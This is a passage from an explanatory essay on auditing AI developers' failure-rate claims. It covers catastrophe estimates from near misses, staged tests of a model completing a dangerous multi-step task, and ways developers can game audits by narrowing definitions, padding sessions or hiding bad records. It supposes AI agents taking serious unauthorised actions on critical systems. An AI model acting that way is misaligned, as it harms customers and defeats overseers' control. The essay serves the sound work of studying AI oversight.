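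A model's clean record can also be due to the people supervising it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses a rule that lets an agent act alone after a person has approved ten of its actions in a row. Ten clean trials can't rule out a 26% failure rate. More importantly, if the reviewer was rejecting the bad actions, the record measures how well the reviewer works rather than how often the agent would fail alone.

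A low rate per session can also produce many events in total. If customers run a billion sessions a year, or 250 million in 90 days, the developer's claim is consistent with 2,500 serious unauthorised actions in those 90 days.

### Catastrophes and near misses

Suppose the developer also claims that its model will cause a catastrophe at most once in 30 years. If the true rate is exactly once in 30 years, the chance of a catastrophe in the next 90 days is 0.8%. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is 8%. Either way, the 90 days will most likely pass without a catastrophe, so the check hardly distinguishes between the two rates. By the rule of three, supporting the claim at 95% confidence would take 90 years without a catastrophe. Ten similar companies could reach that total in nine years, but only if their risks were independent and their models stayed the same.

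The alternative is to break a catastrophe into steps and use near misses to estimate how likely each step is. This made-up example starts from 250 million sessions in 90 days.

| Step | Assumed frequency | Expected number in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes a serious unauthorised action | 1 in 100,000 sessions | 2,500 |
| The action affects a critical system | 1 in 1,000 of these | 2.5 |
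| Nobody notices within an hour | 1 in 10 of these | 0.25 |
| Staff cannot contain the damage | 1 in 100 of these | 0.0025 |

The last figure implies one catastrophe a century. The 90-day check measures the first step well, but it provides only a few cases of the second and probably none of the others. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the steps with the least evidence. If the fault that keeps staff from noticing also disables the backups, the backups might fail to contain half of the unnoticed cases instead of 1%, which would raise the estimate to one catastrophe every two years.

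Evaluators can test the later steps by starting the model from a prepared position, for instance with access to a copy of a critical system. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such tests imply when the model fails at every step. The answer depends on whether a failed attempt erases the model's progress. Suppose that a dangerous task has four steps, each with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and that the model gets 100 attempts in total. Its chance of finishing is about one in a million if every failure sends it back to the start, and 1.8% if it keeps its progress.

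The same set of failed rehearsals can therefore support very different claims. With ten rehearsals at each of four steps and no successes, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can state with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task over 169 attempts is at most 1%, if failures erase all progress. If the model keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only ten attempts.

The proofs of these results require that the model never has a better chance at any step in real use than it had in rehearsal, whatever happened in earlier steps. This is called the transport assumption, and the rehearsals don't test it. A hidden common cause can break it. Suppose that a leaked password makes every step succeed in 1% of real cases, and that every step fails in the rest. Each step then succeeds 1% of the time. Multiplying the rates for two steps gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both succeed, but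 the true chance is 1 in 100 because the same leaked password makes both succeed.

Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts of rare harmful answers by running a larger test, but nobody can run such a test for a catastrophe.

### Narrowing the event

A developer can also pass the check without making the model safer. Suppose the developer defines "serious" as a loss above $10,000, and only one in five harmful actions costs that much. If the true rate is 5 per 100,000, only 1 per 100,000 is counted, and the chance of an alarm falls from 93% to 1.7%. Registering the definition in advance prevents the developer from narrowing it after seeing the records. But the developer may register a narrow definition, and no definition written in advance covers every harm.

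Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study a similar problem on platforms that recommend content. An auditor scores each item for harmfulness and limits the average score of what the platform shows. In their invented catalogue, one harmful item scores 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 after rewording, though both versions are equally harmful. A platform can therefore show only harmful content and still meet a limit of 0.20. Burnat and Davidson prove that such gaming is possible whenever two equivalent versions of an item receive different scores.

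Their remedy is to group equivalent versions and give each the highest score in its group. They prove that this is the smallest increase in scores that treats equivalent versions alike without lowering any of them. They also prove a limit on harm that holds whatever the platform chooses to show:

harmful share ≤ (average corrected score) / α + η

Here α is the lowest corrected score of any harmful group, and η is the largest possible error from wrong labels or groups. With an average score of 0.20, an α of 0.85 and no labelling errors, at most 23.5% of what the platform shows can be harmful. When Burnat and Davidson simulated a platform maximising its own benefit, the correction cut the harmful share from 100% to 7.4%.

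An auditor of AI agents could likewise put deleting, overwriting and encrypting a customer's records in one group, and count each at the severity of the worst. The guarantee depends on publishing accurate groups in advance. If every version of some harmful item scores only 0.05, the formula limits the harmful share to 400%, which rules nothing out. A single wrong label can also defeat the guarantee, because the platform can choose to show only that item. Average agreement between human labellers therefore doesn't give a valid η. Burnat and Davidson tested the method only on invented scores, and they leave out sampling error and lobbying over the groups.

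### Adding easy sessions or hiding bad ones

The developer can also lower the measured rate by inflating the total number of sessions. If its true rate is 5 per 100,000 and it adds four trivial sessions for every real one, the measured rate falls to 1 per 100,000. Deciding in advance which sessions count helps, as does reporting a separate rate for each type of task. But the developer may still be able to steer risky customers towards another product for the 90 days.

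If the developer picks which sessions the auditor examines, it can leave out the bad ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this without showing all the data to an outsider. The developer sends hashes of all its records to several independent servers. A public network then produces a random number that neither side could predict, and this number determines which records the developer must reveal. Anyone can later verify the selection. The draw is fair if at least one of the required servers is honest and too few network members collude to control the number.

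If 50 of 1,000 records are bad and the auditor checks 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad record is 99.6%. If only one record is bad, the chance of finding it is 10%. Random sampling is therefore a good way to estimate a failure rate but a poor way to find a single disaster.

The check has a serious weakness if a developer can secretly repeat the draw and present the best result. If ten of the 1,000 records are bad, a single draw misses all of them 35% of the time, but the best of five draws misses all of them 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having each audit use a name agreed in advance, under which an honest server accepts only one set of records.

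They also calculate the penalty needed to deter a developer from hiding one bad record. With a 10% draw, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain, assuming that a developer who is caught also loses the gain. With five hidden draws, it must be at least 99,999 times the gain, which no court would impose.

Karamuk and colleagues support their security claims with sketched arguments rather than full proofs, and they tested the software on local servers. The method also can't show that the developer submitted every record. If the developer deletes a bad session before making the hash, the draw can't select it. An auditor could compare the number of records with customers' bills, which would reveal large gaps but probably not a few missing sessions.

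### Padding the claim

A cautious developer might claim a failure rate of 5 per 100,000 when it expects 1. It will almost never fail the check, but its customers learn little, much as regulators learned little from banks that overstated their risk in calm years. The remedy is to penalise claims that are too high as well as too low. In 200,000 sessions, a rate of 5 per 100,000 should produce ten failures. If the auditor treats three or fewer as evidence that the claim is too high, it will catch this developer 86% of the time and wrongly flag an accurate claim 1% of the time.

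Penalizing a developer for finding too few events doesn't work for the original claim of 1 per 100,000, because an accurate developer finds no events in 200,000 sessions 14% of the time. The developer would also have to state the rate it expects, since a claim of "at most" 1 per 100,000 allows any lower rate. Even then, a developer that made its model safer in February could be penalized in April. Letting developers with lower claims sell to more customers would discourage padding without punishing improvement, but it would also give them more reason to understate their failure rates.

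### Moving effort to the claims under test

When a check covers only some of a developer's work, the developer's staff have a reason to neglect the rest, like the engineer in the example who was paid for early faults. Choosing the claims at random after the developer has published them makes it harder for staff to predict which work will be checked. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes such a lottery for safety research. Independent teams would try to reproduce or refute a fixed share of the most important claims. Journals and funders would also check the data and code behind randomly chosen papers.

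Navaie says that the expected cost of fabricating evidence rises with the chance of selection. That is true only if selection leads to detection and then a penalty. Suppose a developer publishes 20 claims, two are selected by lottery, and the check catches a false claim 93% of the time. Each false claim then has a 9.3% chance of being caught, so the penalty must be nearly 11 times the gain to deter fabrication. Verifying all 20 claims would reduce the required penalty to about 1.1 times the gain but cost ten times as much as verifying two.

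The lottery is still a proposal, and Navaie concedes that well-funded organisations could produce convincing but hollow evidence even with it in place. Navaie tested only whether people could apply the accompanying scoring scheme, using eight papers, three of which a second person also scored. In a separate pilot, none of the ten papers cited an independent check of its main claim, so a lottery may have little existing verification to build on.

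### Saving bold claims for distant dates

A developer that expects a check after 90 days can be careful about those 90 days and optimistic about the next five years. Requiring linked claims at several horizons makes this harder. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a major incident at 2% for the next 90 days and 10% for the next five years. A constant risk of 2% a quarter gives a 33% chance over five years. For the five-year chance to be only 10%, the risk must fall below 0.5% a quarter right after the first quarter. The developer then has to explain what will cause that fall, and the auditor can check within months whether the promised safeguards are in place.

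Linked claims can also include a partial plan for revisions. For instance, a developer could commit to raising its five-year figure to 20% if six events occur in the first 90 days. Anyone could then spot a broken commitment years before the outcome. However, a developer's figures can be consistent and still all be too low. If it puts the risk of an incident at 0.01% a quarter and 0.2% over five years, but the true risk is 1% a quarter, the first 90 days still have a 99% chance of passing without an incident.
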